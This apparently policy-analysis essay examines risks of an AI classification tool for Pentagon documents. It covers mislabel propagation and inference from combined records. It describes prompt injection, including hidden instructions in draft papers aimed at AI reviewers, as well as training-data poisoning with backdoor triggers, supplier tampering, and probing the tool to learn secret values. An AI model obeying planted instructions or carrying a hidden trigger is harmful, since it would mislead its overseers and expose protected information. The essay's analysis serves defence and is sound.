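In the earlier example, software misreads a smudged "S" and lists the radar's range as Unclassified. In the first month, analysts write 40 reports that give the range, and the tool suggests "Unclassified" each time. Other writers use each report as a source for three more documents, so 160 documents contain the mistake. The later writers may never have opened the guide. They copied a figure from an unclassified report, which is normally safe.

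One of the documents is a briefing for an allied air force. The ally's staff translate it, save it in their own system and use the figure in a planning document. Some of the American reports also go into the tool's next training data. The new model then learns to mark radar ranges as Unclassified, and correcting the database won't change that.

When the director fixes the line, everyone who uses the database sees the correction immediately, which is an advantage over paper guides. Finding the 160 documents is harder. The order requires people who derive markings from several sources to list them, but an Unclassified report doesn't need to cite a guide, so staff have to search for the number itself, including rounded versions and versions in miles, and ask the ally to do the same.

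The mistake doesn't make the range legally unclassified. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the director must check the original classification and decide whether to keep, lower or, in rare cases, raise it. She can declassify the range if it has spread so widely that protecting it is unrealistic. She must also assess the damage and the cost of countermeasures, which she can start before the assessment is finished. These may include changing plans or the system's design. For a radar whose range is known, that could mean moving it or adding a second one to cover the gap, which costs far more than correcting the classification in a database.

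If the line had been too high instead, the ally would not have received the briefing. The ally might never have complained, since it wouldn't have known the briefing existed.

### Josh Wallin's assessment

Wallin, the military AI researcher Lawrence interviewed about the pilot, worries first about speed. If a tool marks a sensitive document wrongly and shares it, he asked, "will someone not catch it?"

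A person who marks 30 documents a day and misunderstands a line may mislabel a few dozen files before a colleague notices, while a tool could mislabel thousands in an afternoon. These errors do the most harm when the marking also controls who receives the file, so his warning about partners with weak cybersecurity matters here too. If the tool sends a document to six allies within a minute, the document is only as safe as the least secure of them, and an American official can't recall it by changing the label.

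Wallin is probably right that the vast majority of information isn't sensitive enough to worry about, and this is the best reason not to exaggerate these risks. Most wrong markings will concern routine material such as canteen contracts and last year's training schedules. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed. A short trial could show how many markings were wrong, but probably not whether a partner had leaked something, because an enemy who obtains a secret has every reason to hide it.

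His third warning, about adversaries who piece together secrets from declassified fragments, limits his reassurance because those fragments may be the documents that nobody worries about.

### How harmless records reveal a secret

The Obama administration's order allows classification by compilation only when the combined items reveal a connection that meets the standards for classification and that no single item already reveals.

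Suppose a guide makes the destination of a radar crew Secret until the crew arrives. Three offices each produce an unclassified record. (The airfield, like the radar, is invented.)

| Record | Contents | What it reveals alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | A depot will send filters for this type of radar to Northfield airfield by 12 May | Someone at Northfield expects to need the filters |
| Roster | The 26 members of one radar crew can't take leave from 14 May to 30 August | The crew will be busy somewhere |
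| Flight notice | A large transport aircraft will land at Northfield on 14 May | The airfield expects heavy cargo |

A reader can combine them like this:

1. The delivery and the flight notice name the same airfield, two days apart. Something heavy that needs radar filters is probably arriving on 14 May.
2. The roster concerns people who operate that type of radar, and their leave stops on the same day.
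3. The crew will therefore probably take its radar to Northfield on 14 May and stay until the end of August.

The last step is a guess, but a good one, and an enemy could use it to put the airfield under surveillance before the crew arrives. The enemy would need the roster to know which crew was coming and for how long, and the delivery to connect that crew to Northfield.

A tool that judges documents one at a time will correctly mark all three Unclassified, so making it more accurate at this task won't help. Somebody has to give it the task of working out what a new record would reveal to a reader who already has the others.

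That is difficult even for a capable model. The records are in separate logistics, personnel and aviation systems, and their owners may have written them weeks apart. Once any two are public, releasing the third reveals what all three show together. The flight notice may have to be public for safety reasons, and it would then be sensible to withhold the roster. A tool that looks only at the latest record would classify the flight notice instead if it came last.

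#### Using AI to find the connections

AI could help a lot with the search. A program can extract the places, dates, units and equipment from each record and link records that share them. It can then start from the facts that the guides protect, such as a crew's future destination, and look for chains of records that reveal them. Another method is to give a language model only the records that are about to become public and ask it where the crew is going. If it answers Northfield, an enemy with a similar model could learn the destination from the same records.

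An undated blog post from Canisius, a university in Buffalo, New York, describes giving ChatGPT descriptions of two invented creatures. The model combined them to suggest that one might dislike the other's barking, which neither description mentioned. The inference is trivial, and it doesn't show how well a model would draw inferences from thousands of military records. But the post also compares language models with the Pentagon's older inference systems, which used a limited set of human-written rules. People could check those rules in advance to see what the system might reveal. Nobody can list everything a language model might infer, so the Pentagon can't guarantee that the model's answers will stay at the same classification level as its sources.

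The post also describes a problem with using a Top Secret model to check a Secret model's answers. If the Top Secret model reports that an answer contains Top Secret information, the Secret system holds something it shouldn't, and staff must take it offline and clean it. The same problem would arise in the radar example, because an alert that these three records together reveal a deployment is itself Secret. The search therefore has to run on a classified network, and the clerk who wrote the roster may not be allowed to know why someone changed it.

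#### Why not mark every combination?

A program can't simply test every group of records. The number of ways to choose three records from *n* is

*n* × (*n* − 1) × (*n* − 2) / 6.

For 1,000 records, that is about 166 million groups. If the program raised a false alarm for only one group in a million, it would raise 166 false alarms for 1,000 records and about 167,000 for 10,000 records. Starting from the protected facts avoids most of these false alarms, but it finds only the secrets already listed in a guide.

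It would not be sensible either to classify every record that could form part of a revealing group, because almost any delivery, roster or flight notice could. Pilots need flight notices, families need rosters to plan holidays, and many people who handle these records have no clearance. The Department of Defense's manual tells officials to avoid classifying a compilation just because it puts a lot of information in one place. They must be able to explain the damage that disclosure could cause, and the combination must reveal something new.

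Instead, the director can keep the individual records unclassified and make only the combination Secret, so that nobody may write all three facts in one unclassified email. The manual requires officials to consider such combinations when they write a guide, and to describe them clearly enough for users to apply. But classifying the combination restrains only people who follow the guide. If an enemy can obtain the separate records, the better remedy is to change what one of them shows, perhaps by sending the filters to a regional depot. Even then, the enemy may have a photograph or a sailor's social media post that the Pentagon doesn't know about, so no search of the Pentagon's records can find every dangerous combination.

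ACME's database would be a compilation too. The manual forbids the public release of even unclassified guides, and officials may give them extra protection because their combined entries may identify critical information. The Pentagon's technical library now keeps only guides classified Secret or below, but a single reference for all original decisions would presumably have to include the Top Secret decisions, or at least link to them. Anyone who broke into it would get a list of what the American military most wants to hide, with a sentence on the damage each disclosure would do. Separate databases for each level would reduce that danger but make conflicts between guides harder to find.

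### Text that a model treats as an instruction

A language model usually receives its instructions, the guide and the document as one long piece of text. The model can't reliably distinguish the Pentagon's text from the document author's. Someone can therefore add a passage meant to influence the model, a technique known as prompt injection. The passage may be somewhere human readers won't notice it, such as in a file's hidden fields.

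Almost anyone whose words end up in a military file could try this, including a foreign subcontractor, a member of the public who writes to a base, or an enemy who expects American troops to capture a document. An outsider can't usually plant a passage in an analyst's own report, but the analyst may attach the outsider's document to it, and the model will read both.

There is good evidence that people will try to manipulate the tool. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in 17 draft scientific papers, telling any AI model that reviewed them to give a favourable opinion. Some had used white text on a white background. The task was much like ACME's, since a model was judging a document written by people who stood to gain from the judgement.

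The simplest defence is to give the model only what a human reader can see, for example by turning each page into an image and extracting the text again. The Pentagon can also limit what the model does. If the model can return only a level, a guide line and the sentence it covers, ordinary software can check that the line exists and has that level, and the analyst can check whether the line fits the sentence. The model shouldn't be able to move the file. A model like the Lincoln Laboratory's DeBERTa, which chooses a label and doesn't follow written instructions, is less exposed to this attack, although unusual wording can still mislead it.

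These measures won't stop a false statement written in ordinary, visible prose, such as a claim that the radar's range has already appeared in a sales brochure. People fall for such statements too. A suspicious reviewer would ask to see the brochure, and the tool should require it too.

### Corrupted training data and guides

Someone who can add documents to the training data can teach the model a wrong rule, or a hidden rule that applies only when a particular phrase appears. This person could be an employee, a contractor who prepares the data, or an intruder in the system where it is stored. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of several sizes. Larger models needed no more poisoned documents than smaller ones, even though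 they had trained on far more text.

The trigger in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The experiment doesn't show that someone could as easily teach a model to mark jamming frequencies Unclassified. Still, it suggests that a few bad documents can affect a model even when they are part of a large collection.

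Changing a guide is easier than corrupting a model, and its effect is more predictable. If an intruder changes the entry for one fact from "S" to "U", every later document about that fact will get the wrong marking. Digital signatures are a good defence. When the director approves an entry, software computes a code from the text using a private key that only she controls. If anyone then changes a single letter, the code no longer matches and ACME can refuse to use the entry. Staff would also catch the change if they compared the database every night with a separate copy of the approved guides.

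The Pentagon can record where each training document came from and limit how many come from any one source. It can also keep the tool from learning from its own accepted suggestions unless a person has independently checked them. These safeguards don't help if the director signs a bad entry. Somebody who wants to lower the protection of one fact may do better to put the change on line 340 of a long draft, for her to approve with the rest, than to tamper with the training data.

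### A compromised supplier

The company that supplies the model could introduce a fault by accident, or one of its employees could do so deliberately. A foreign intelligence service could break into the company and alter the model before delivery. The supplier may also train the model to follow policies that the Pentagon doesn't share, which could affect the model's answers even though it isn't sabotage.

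The Pentagon's best-known dispute with a supplier is weak evidence of this danger, because it doesn't show that anyone tampered with a model. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The disagreement was over the company's demand for assurances that the military wouldn't use its products for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most closely guarded secrets*). Anthropic sued to lift the ban. The dispute shows that a supplier can quickly become unavailable for political or commercial reasons, so the Pentagon needs to be able to replace a model without changing what counts as secret.

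Less time for checks is a more direct concern. The business news site PYMNTS reports that, according to industry participants, approving AI systems for classified networks used to take 18 months or more and now takes under three months. Some of the saved time may have been paperwork. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide testing and evaluation of major weapons systems, and that rules on AI risk may weaken. ACME isn't a weapon, so the cuts may not affect it. A fast approval would be less worrying if the Pentagon published which tests it had kept.

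To reduce the risk, the Pentagon can run a fixed copy of the model on its own servers, with no connection to the supplier, and confirm that nobody has altered the copy since testing. It can require each updated version to pass the tests again, using documents the supplier has never seen. A second company's model could mark a sample of the same documents, and people could examine those the two models mark differently.

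Testing can still miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions. If a model behaves normally except when a document contains a certain phrase, testers would have to try that phrase to find the fault. Comparing its output with a second model's helps unless both learned from the same corrupted source, which is possible because many models train on much of the same public text.

### Insiders who write for the machine

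An analyst can manipulate the tool by changing what a report says, without breaking into any system. Somebody who wants a report to circulate widely can describe the radar's performance vaguely enough to get an Unclassified marking but clearly enough for an informed reader to understand. Somebody who wants to hide a report can add sensitive details. In the earlier example of the skipped test, the programme office could add the jamming frequency to its embarrassing memorandum and let the tool mark it Top Secret. The order forbids classifying information to hide embarrassment, but the tool would have applied the guide correctly.

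People already do this with human reviewers, but the tool makes it easier to practise. An analyst who asks a security officer about eight versions of the same sentence will attract attention, whereas a program will assess all eight in a few seconds. The researchers who hid instructions in their papers were similar insiders, but public evidence of analysts gaming a classification tool is lacking, as hardly any such tools have been in use long enough to provide it.

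The Pentagon could limit repeated checks of nearly identical text, or send them to a reviewer. It should do so carefully, because honest writers also rephrase sentences until they can share them, and the order directs them to write for the lowest possible classification level when practicable. The number of attempts is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. A reviewer has to read the versions and judge whether the writer removed the secret or only disguised it.

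Marking each paragraph separately helps with the memorandum. A reviewer can also ask why a report about a missed test needs to include the frequency, but that requires some knowledge of the office, which a tool with only the document won't have. A careful insider who understands both the guide and the tool will probably get some documents through, as one can now.

### Leaders who change the rules

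The most powerful way to manipulate ACME may be to use it as designed, because an official who controls a guide or a threshold can, with one instruction, change how thousands of records are treated.

The State Department's test on cables from 1997 shows how much somebody could change the results without making a false statement about any cable. The model left cables it could not classify with confidence to people. Setting it to withhold all of those cables instead would have kept secret about 26,790 that reviewers had declassified. Setting it to declassify them all would have cleared about 1,640 that reviewers had exempted.

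With paper records, a leader who wanted to hide this much would need many reviewers to cooperate, and some might refuse or complain to an inspector. There is no public case of a leader using an AI classification tool to hide or release records in bulk. The evidence for the risk is mostly that officials have long used secrecy to avoid embarrassment, which is why the order forbids classifying information for that purpose.

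The order also contains a more practical obstacle. If a journalist requests unclassified test reports on the radar under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon can still classify them, provided it has never officially released them. But it must do so document by document, with the personal participation or under the direction of the agency head, the deputy or the senior official in charge of classification. A new rule that automatically made all the reports Secret wouldn't meet that requirement. The protection applies only once the request has arrived, so a leader who expects one can change the guide beforehand.

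A leader could use bulk release to publish records that flatter the government or embarrass its predecessor, citing the order's requirement to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification. The Pentagon's separate review before publication would provide a check, unless the same leader also controls that review.

ACME could show how many records a proposed change would affect, and hold any large change until a second official from outside the programme approves it. A delay of several days would also give the owners of the records time to object. Urgent decisions would need an exception. The manual already lets officials issue interim guidance in a signed memorandum, provided they coordinate it with similar programmes, and a leader in a hurry might use that route to avoid scrutiny. The department could therefore require someone to review every emergency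 change soon afterwards.

The order also requires agency heads to review all their classification guidance periodically, with subject experts, and to publish an unclassified report on the results. That could expose a pattern of suspicious changes, though perhaps years later. These controls make secret abuse harder, but they can't stop a leader who has the legal authority to change a rule and persuades or replaces the people who object.

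### Models that learn the secrets themselves

A model can also reveal classified information even when every document is marked correctly. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that, until then, models on classified networks could read such data to answer a question but didn't learn from it. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the model itself.

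The work would take place in accredited data centres, and the Pentagon would still own the data. It planned to try the models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Company employees would see classified data only rarely, and only with the right clearance.

Those precautions deal mainly with outsiders. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* describes a warning from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He said that if the whole department used the same model, it could give classified information to staff who weren't cleared to see it. The department already has a shared platform, GenAI.mil, which is meant to give all personnel access to commercial models, according to the Department of War's website. Officials told German that more than a million people had used it. In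 April 2026 the platform was for unclassified work only, so the risk Mehta described applied to future versions.

To see a secret, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a reason to know it for their job. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German the example of an analyst of Iraq who asks a shared assistant for the real names of American agents in Asia. If the model learned those names in training, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Developers can train it to refuse, but that is much weaker protection than keeping the names out of its training data.

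The alternative is to keep the secrets outside the model. A system using retrieval-augmented generation first checks which document libraries a user may open, then searches only those and passes the relevant passages to the model. The analyst of Iraq gets no answer about agents in Asia because the system never retrieves those files. Many secure systems also delete the question and the answer when the session ends. Raymond has a commercial interest in this approach because he runs a company that prepares documents for such systems, but the argument for it is sound. In seconds, staff can remove a file from a library or change who may open it, but it is difficult to remove one fact from a trained model or to prove that it is gone.

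For ACME, this favours a model that looks up the guides over one that has learned from classified files. A classification tool can leak information even if it outputs only classification levels. Suppose someone without access to the radar programme enters "the maximum range is 250 kilometres" and gets "Unclassified", then tries 290 and gets "Secret". If the tool bases its answer on whether the figure is correct, he has learned the range. If it applies the rule about detections beyond 280 kilometres, he has learned something about the rule. ACME should therefore use a guide only for people allowed to read it, and send everyone else's questions to the director's office.

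Retrieval can also leak secrets, because the system uses each file's markings to decide which library it belongs in. If a mistaken line in the classification guide makes the radar reports Unclassified, they will go into a library that everyone can search. The model will then find the radar's range and give it to anyone who asks, even if it was never trained on classified information.

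## Who is accountable for a wrong decision

When a wrong marking exposes a secret, people ask who is accountable, but they may mean different things. Some want to know how the mistake happened, and others want someone to punish. The people who still have to use the tool want to know who can correct the mistake and stop it from happening again.

An analyst who marks a report by hand can explain why he chose its classification level, faces a penalty if he was careless, and can be more careful next time. If he accepts a tool's suggestion, he may still face the penalty, but he can't explain how the tool reached its answer or change how it handles the next report. An engineer at the supplier may be able to explain the answer and change the tool, yet face no penalty for the mistake.

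### What the order punishes

The order, as published on the Information Security Oversight Office's website, allows sanctions against government employees and contractors who "knowingly, willfully, or negligently" disclose properly classified information to unauthorised people or classify information in violation of the order. The sanctions include reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of access to classified information. An analyst can therefore be punished for negligence even if he meant no harm, but not for a mistake he made despite taking reasonable care.

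A supervisor must promptly remove the classification authority of anyone who shows "reckless disregard or a pattern of error" in applying the classification standards. A tool that mislabels 500 reports in the same way has shown a pattern of error, but it has no classification authority to remove, and this rule doesn't require the Air Force to switch it off, though the pilot's own rules could.

Under the order, over-classification and under-classification can both be violations, and agencies must notify the Information Security Oversight Office of both. In practice, officials have punished only under-classification. Aftergood (2014), in *Overclassification*, could find no case in which anyone had held a classifier accountable for abusing the authority to classify. In 2013, a Marine Corps officer had complained about the classification of "trophy images" from Afghanistan, including one of Marines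 urinating on human remains. Goitein told senators in 2023 that officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, but that nobody had faced serious consequences for over-classification.

The inspectors general of 13 agencies looked for over-classification in 2013 and again in 2016. Five found instances the first time and three the second, according to CIGIE (2019), the inspectors' joint council. More found that their agencies didn't fully follow the classification rules (11 in 2013 and seven in 2016).

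Negligent over-classification is difficult to prove against a particular person. The Pentagon's inspector general treated classification mainly as a matter of procedure, and the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* points out that there was no generally accepted definition of over-classification to apply. An official accused of classifying the radar's range too highly can reply that disclosure might have caused serious damage, and another competent official may well agree. That defence is not available to an analyst whose report appears on a foreign website.

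### One wrong marking, party by party

Suppose the director's guide now makes any detection beyond 280 kilometres Secret. The analyst works with pilots, so he writes that the radar picked up a target at 157 nautical miles. That is about 290 kilometres, so the report should be Secret, but the tool compares 157 with 280 and suggests "Unclassified". He accepts the suggestion, the report goes onto an unclassified network, and a foreign intelligence service reads it there.

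Suppose also that a test six weeks earlier had shown the tool sometimes confused units. The supplier and the Air Force office running the pilot received the results, but the analysts and the director did not.

| Party | What they knew | What they could have changed | What they could face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | The distance and its unit, and the guide line if the tool displayed it | The marking on this report | A reprimand, suspension or loss of access, if he was negligent |
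| Radar director | Why the range matters, but not how the tool reads her guide | The guide, by adding the limit in nautical miles | Sanctions if she was negligent; loss of authority for a pattern of error |
| Secretary of the Air Force, as executive agent | Whatever his staff told him about the test | Whether the tool went into use before a repair | The order's sanctions in theory; dismissal or questions from Congress in practice |
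| Under secretary for intelligence and security | How thoroughly the policy required users to check | That policy | The same |
| Chief information officer | How the networks were protected and how fast the tool would spread | Technical checks on files leaving a secure network | The same |
| Supplier | That the tool confused units | The software, with the government's approval | Whatever the contract provides, including losing it |

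The analyst is the easiest to punish because his name is on the report. Whether he deserves it depends on what he saw and how long he had. If the tool displayed the line from the classification guide next to his sentence and he had five minutes, a supervisor could fairly call him careless. If it displayed only a green tick and he had 200 more suggestions to review before lunch, a careful person might well have made the same mistake.

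The director did nothing wrong. Her line was clear to any human reader, and she had no reason to expect software to ignore the unit. She could have caught the problem if someone had shown her how the tool applied her line to a few sample sentences before she approved the entry.

The order might also apply to the people who deploy the tool. It defines a violation as any knowing, wilful or negligent action that "could reasonably be expected to result in an unauthorized disclosure", and it doesn't limit this to people who handle documents. An official who deploys a tool despite a warning that it confuses units has arguably taken such an action, and so has a manager who sets a pace that leaves no time for checking. This would be a new use of the rule, and the Air Force secretary could reply that nobody told him about the warning. The pilot programme could remove that excuse by requiring him,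 or a named deputy, to read the test results and sign the decision to proceed.

The under secretary and the chief information officer could each blame the other for the disclosure. It happened partly because users had too little time and partly because the file could leave the network without a second check, and fixing either problem might have prevented it. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the Defense Department "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

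The supplier knew the most about the fault but may not be free to repair it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The rule sensibly protects against tampering, but it also means that if the supplier offers a repair and the Air Force takes five weeks to approve it, the Air Force bears much of the responsibility for the errors made during those weeks.

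The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including its policy on reliability. A single mix-up over a unit is unlikely to meet that standard, so a contract for ACME would need its own terms, such as a deadline for reporting known faults and a payment that depends on independent test results.

### When nobody notices

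The same fault can also cause a harmless report to be classified Secret. The analyst writes that the crew's tents stood 300 metres from the antenna, the tool compares 300 with 280, and he accepts its label of "Secret". An allied unit about to camp beside a similar radar never receives the report. There is no leak to investigate, so none of the six parties learns that anything went wrong.

The order says that people with authorised access who believe something is wrongly classified are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. *A Self-Correcting Classification System?* (Aftergood, 2021) describes a challenge that led the Pentagon to declassify information about military personnel overseas. But the allied unit has no report to challenge, and the analyst has little reason to object, because he may lose his clearance if he wrongly lowers the marking but will almost certainly hear nothing more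 about it if he leaves it too high.

Users who respond to these incentives will mostly raise a tool's suggestions and seldom lower them. Say the tool makes 100 wrong suggestions, half of them too low and half too high. If users catch 30 of the low ones but only five of the high ones, 20 reports end up with too little protection and 45 with too much. The office's markings then lean towards secrecy even though the tool's errors were evenly split. The Air Force could measure this by counting how often users raise and lower the tool's suggestions, and how often each kind of change is right. It could also protect users from sanctions if they lower a marking in good faith and cite the line of the classification guide they relied on.

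### Does it help to have a person decide?

Officials usually answer these worries by insisting that a human remains responsible. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, make its personnel responsible for the "development, deployment, and use" of AI, so responsibility extends beyond the person using the system. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that service members must know a system's limits so they don't simply default to its judgment.

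Experiments on automation bias show that people find it hard to reject a wrong suggestion from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap may be due to right suggestions helping the radiologists, rather than wrong ones misleading them.

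Training doesn't solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The group that received sound advice scored 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial was small, and the paper was a preprint.

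In a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the military task of identifying aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some analysts more trusting of AI.

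None of these experiments tested people classifying information. Analysts know their own reports, which should help them catch a tool's mistakes, whereas a radiologist sees each image for the first time. But a good classification tool would be wrong much less often than the tools in the medical studies, so its users would have fewer reminders to stay alert.

#### The cost of checking

Suppose a command receives 10,000 suggestions a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take 83 staff-hours, and checking each for five minutes would take 833. If a person can do six hours of careful review a day, the command would need 14 reviewers for the shorter check and 139 for the longer one. In 30 seconds, a reviewer can see that a line in the guide and a sentence concern the same radar, but probably can't convert nautical miles, find out whether another guide applies and consider what the sentence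 reveals when combined with last week's report.

The 14 people could instead take a tenth of the suggestions and spend five minutes on each. The table is based on the assumptions that 100 of the 10,000 suggestions are wrong, that a quick look catches 20% of the errors it covers, and that a careful review catches 80%.

| How the 83 hours are spent | Errors caught |
| --- | --- |
| 30 seconds on every suggestion | 20 |
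| Five minutes on a random tenth | 8 |
| Five minutes on a tenth that contains half the errors | 40 |

Under these assumptions, the careful review is better only if the chosen tenth contains more than a quarter of all the errors. That may be possible, since a program can pick out sentences with numbers near a limit, or suggestions that would send a document to a less secure network. But then nobody looks at the other 9,000 suggestions. The official who chose to skip them should answer for them, even if the software puts an analyst's name on each one.

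#### Reviewers who take the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that responsibility for a failure often falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the machine. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

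A 2018 case from Arizona partly fits her description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But federal investigators also faulted Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly, when it was well known that people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

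In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that requiring it can do harm, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty tool and treat the human as the safeguard. He would require the agency to show that the tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before anyone relies on either.

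A good reply to Elish and Green is that review can work better under the right conditions. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. This suggests that holding analysts accountable for accuracy helps, and that supervisors can't expect the same benefit from praising them for how quickly they clear documents.

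The design of the screen also affects how much people rely on an AI system. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before they followed an AI system's advice, such as having them decide for themselves first. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did. Participants disliked the most effective designs most, so an office under pressure would be tempted to turn them off.

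An analyst could choose a classification level before seeing ACME's suggestion, then explain any change of mind in a sentence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011) describes a similar proposal from a 2011 Brennan Center report, which recommended a short written explanation for every classification decision on the theory that people who had to justify secrecy would choose it less often. An explanation written by the tool may still help a later reader, but it won't make the analyst think through the decision.

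Deliberate errors could also set a fair standard for negligence. If analysts with the same workload catch nine in ten wrong suggestions of a certain kind, a supervisor has grounds to question one who misses several. If they catch only three in ten, missing one is normal, and whoever designed the job is at fault. The Air Force would need to run this check regularly, because the catch rate will probably fall as people come to trust the tool.

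### Secrecy on top of opacity

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes secret government decisions even harder to oversee. Outsiders often can't see what national security agencies do, and the agencies' own staff often can't see how an AI system reached its recommendation. She calls the combination a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*.

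The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book, describes a problem it calls "double unaccountability". After a drone strike that kills civilians, secrecy can make it hard to tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA was responsible. If an algorithm contributed, somebody must also work out whether the fault lay with its developers, its training data or its users. Some developers are private contractors, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to them.

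Deeks also expects power to move from lawyers and policymakers to engineers, who decide which outcomes a system prioritises even if they have no legal training. For example, a programmer could edit a settings file to change the threshold at which ACME recommends protection, without amending any guide. She adds that lawyers may struggle to tell whether they can permit AI when a law assumes that a human will make the judgement, as the classification order does.

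Her main examples are targeting, surveillance and cyber operations. Her argument is stronger in one respect for a classification tool, because the tool helps decide which evidence outsiders may see, including evidence of its own mistakes. A memo explaining how ACME exposed the radar's range would have to repeat the range, so the memo would be Secret too.

The argument is weaker in another respect. A system that picks out suspicious behaviour in drone footage may have no written rule to check its answer against, whereas a classification marking should rest on a specific line in a guide. If ACME records that line, the sentence being marked, the model version and the user's response, an investigator may learn more than she would from an analyst trying to remember why he chose "Unclassified" eight months ago. People's reasoning is also hard to inspect, and they can invent a reason afterwards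 without realising it.

Deeks wants Congress to require reports on the government's use of national security AI. She also wants the executive branch to set up a process for several agencies to review high-risk tools. She mentions that Volvo accepts responsibility in advance for accidents involving its self-driving cars. The Pentagon could do something similar by naming one office to answer for every ACME error until an investigation finds a more specific cause. Even when that office wasn't at fault, it would have a strong reason to find out who was.

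### The June memorandum

President Trump signed his memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. In a summary, the White House promised "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software can't be part of it.

The memorandum also requires commanders and agency heads to "remain responsible and accountable", but this applies to the duties in the same paragraph, which are to respect civil liberties and not to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. A commander whose staff put the radar's range on an unclassified network has not breached any of those duties. The passage on autonomous weapons, which AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasised, doesn't cover classification tools either.

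The requirement that AI systems be "controllable" is more useful here. The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. If the Air Force can't tell which reports ACME marked with a faulty rule, or can't stop ACME from using that rule, ACME doesn't meet the definition.

The memorandum set deadlines for more detailed rules. A policy on governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, by 3 September, and standard testing methods were due for White House review within 120 days, by 3 October. Feinberg ordered the ACME pilot two days after the second deadline. If both documents exist, they could settle some of the questions the memorandum leaves open.

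The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Like the classification order, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so its accountability rules depend on officials applying them to each other.

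### GAO's review of ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which the congressional auditor published on 14 October 2026, gives some evidence of how the Pentagon assigns responsibility for AI in practice. The department had 378 reported AI projects in February 2026. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) has the main responsibility for AI policy. The CDAO is a different official from the chief information officer who helps with the ACME pilot. The military services and defence agencies are responsible for carrying out that policy.

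That division makes sense because one central office can't supervise hundreds of projects, but it works less well when that office has hardly any staff. By February the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions, and officials didn't expect to fill the rest while they reorganised. The council that coordinates this work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Since then the CDAO has reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary, who ordered the ACME pilot.

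GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in using them in operations. For four projects, none of the requirements matched the department's six principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment.

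Ten projects are too few to represent 378, as GAO warned, and some were at an early stage. The survey ended in August 2025, more than a year before Feinberg's order, so it doesn't show how well the Air Force is managing ACME. But the missing answers on monitoring matter for any such tool. If nobody monitors the outputs, nobody will notice that the tool keeps marking reports in nautical miles Unclassified, and only the analysts who accepted those markings will be on record.

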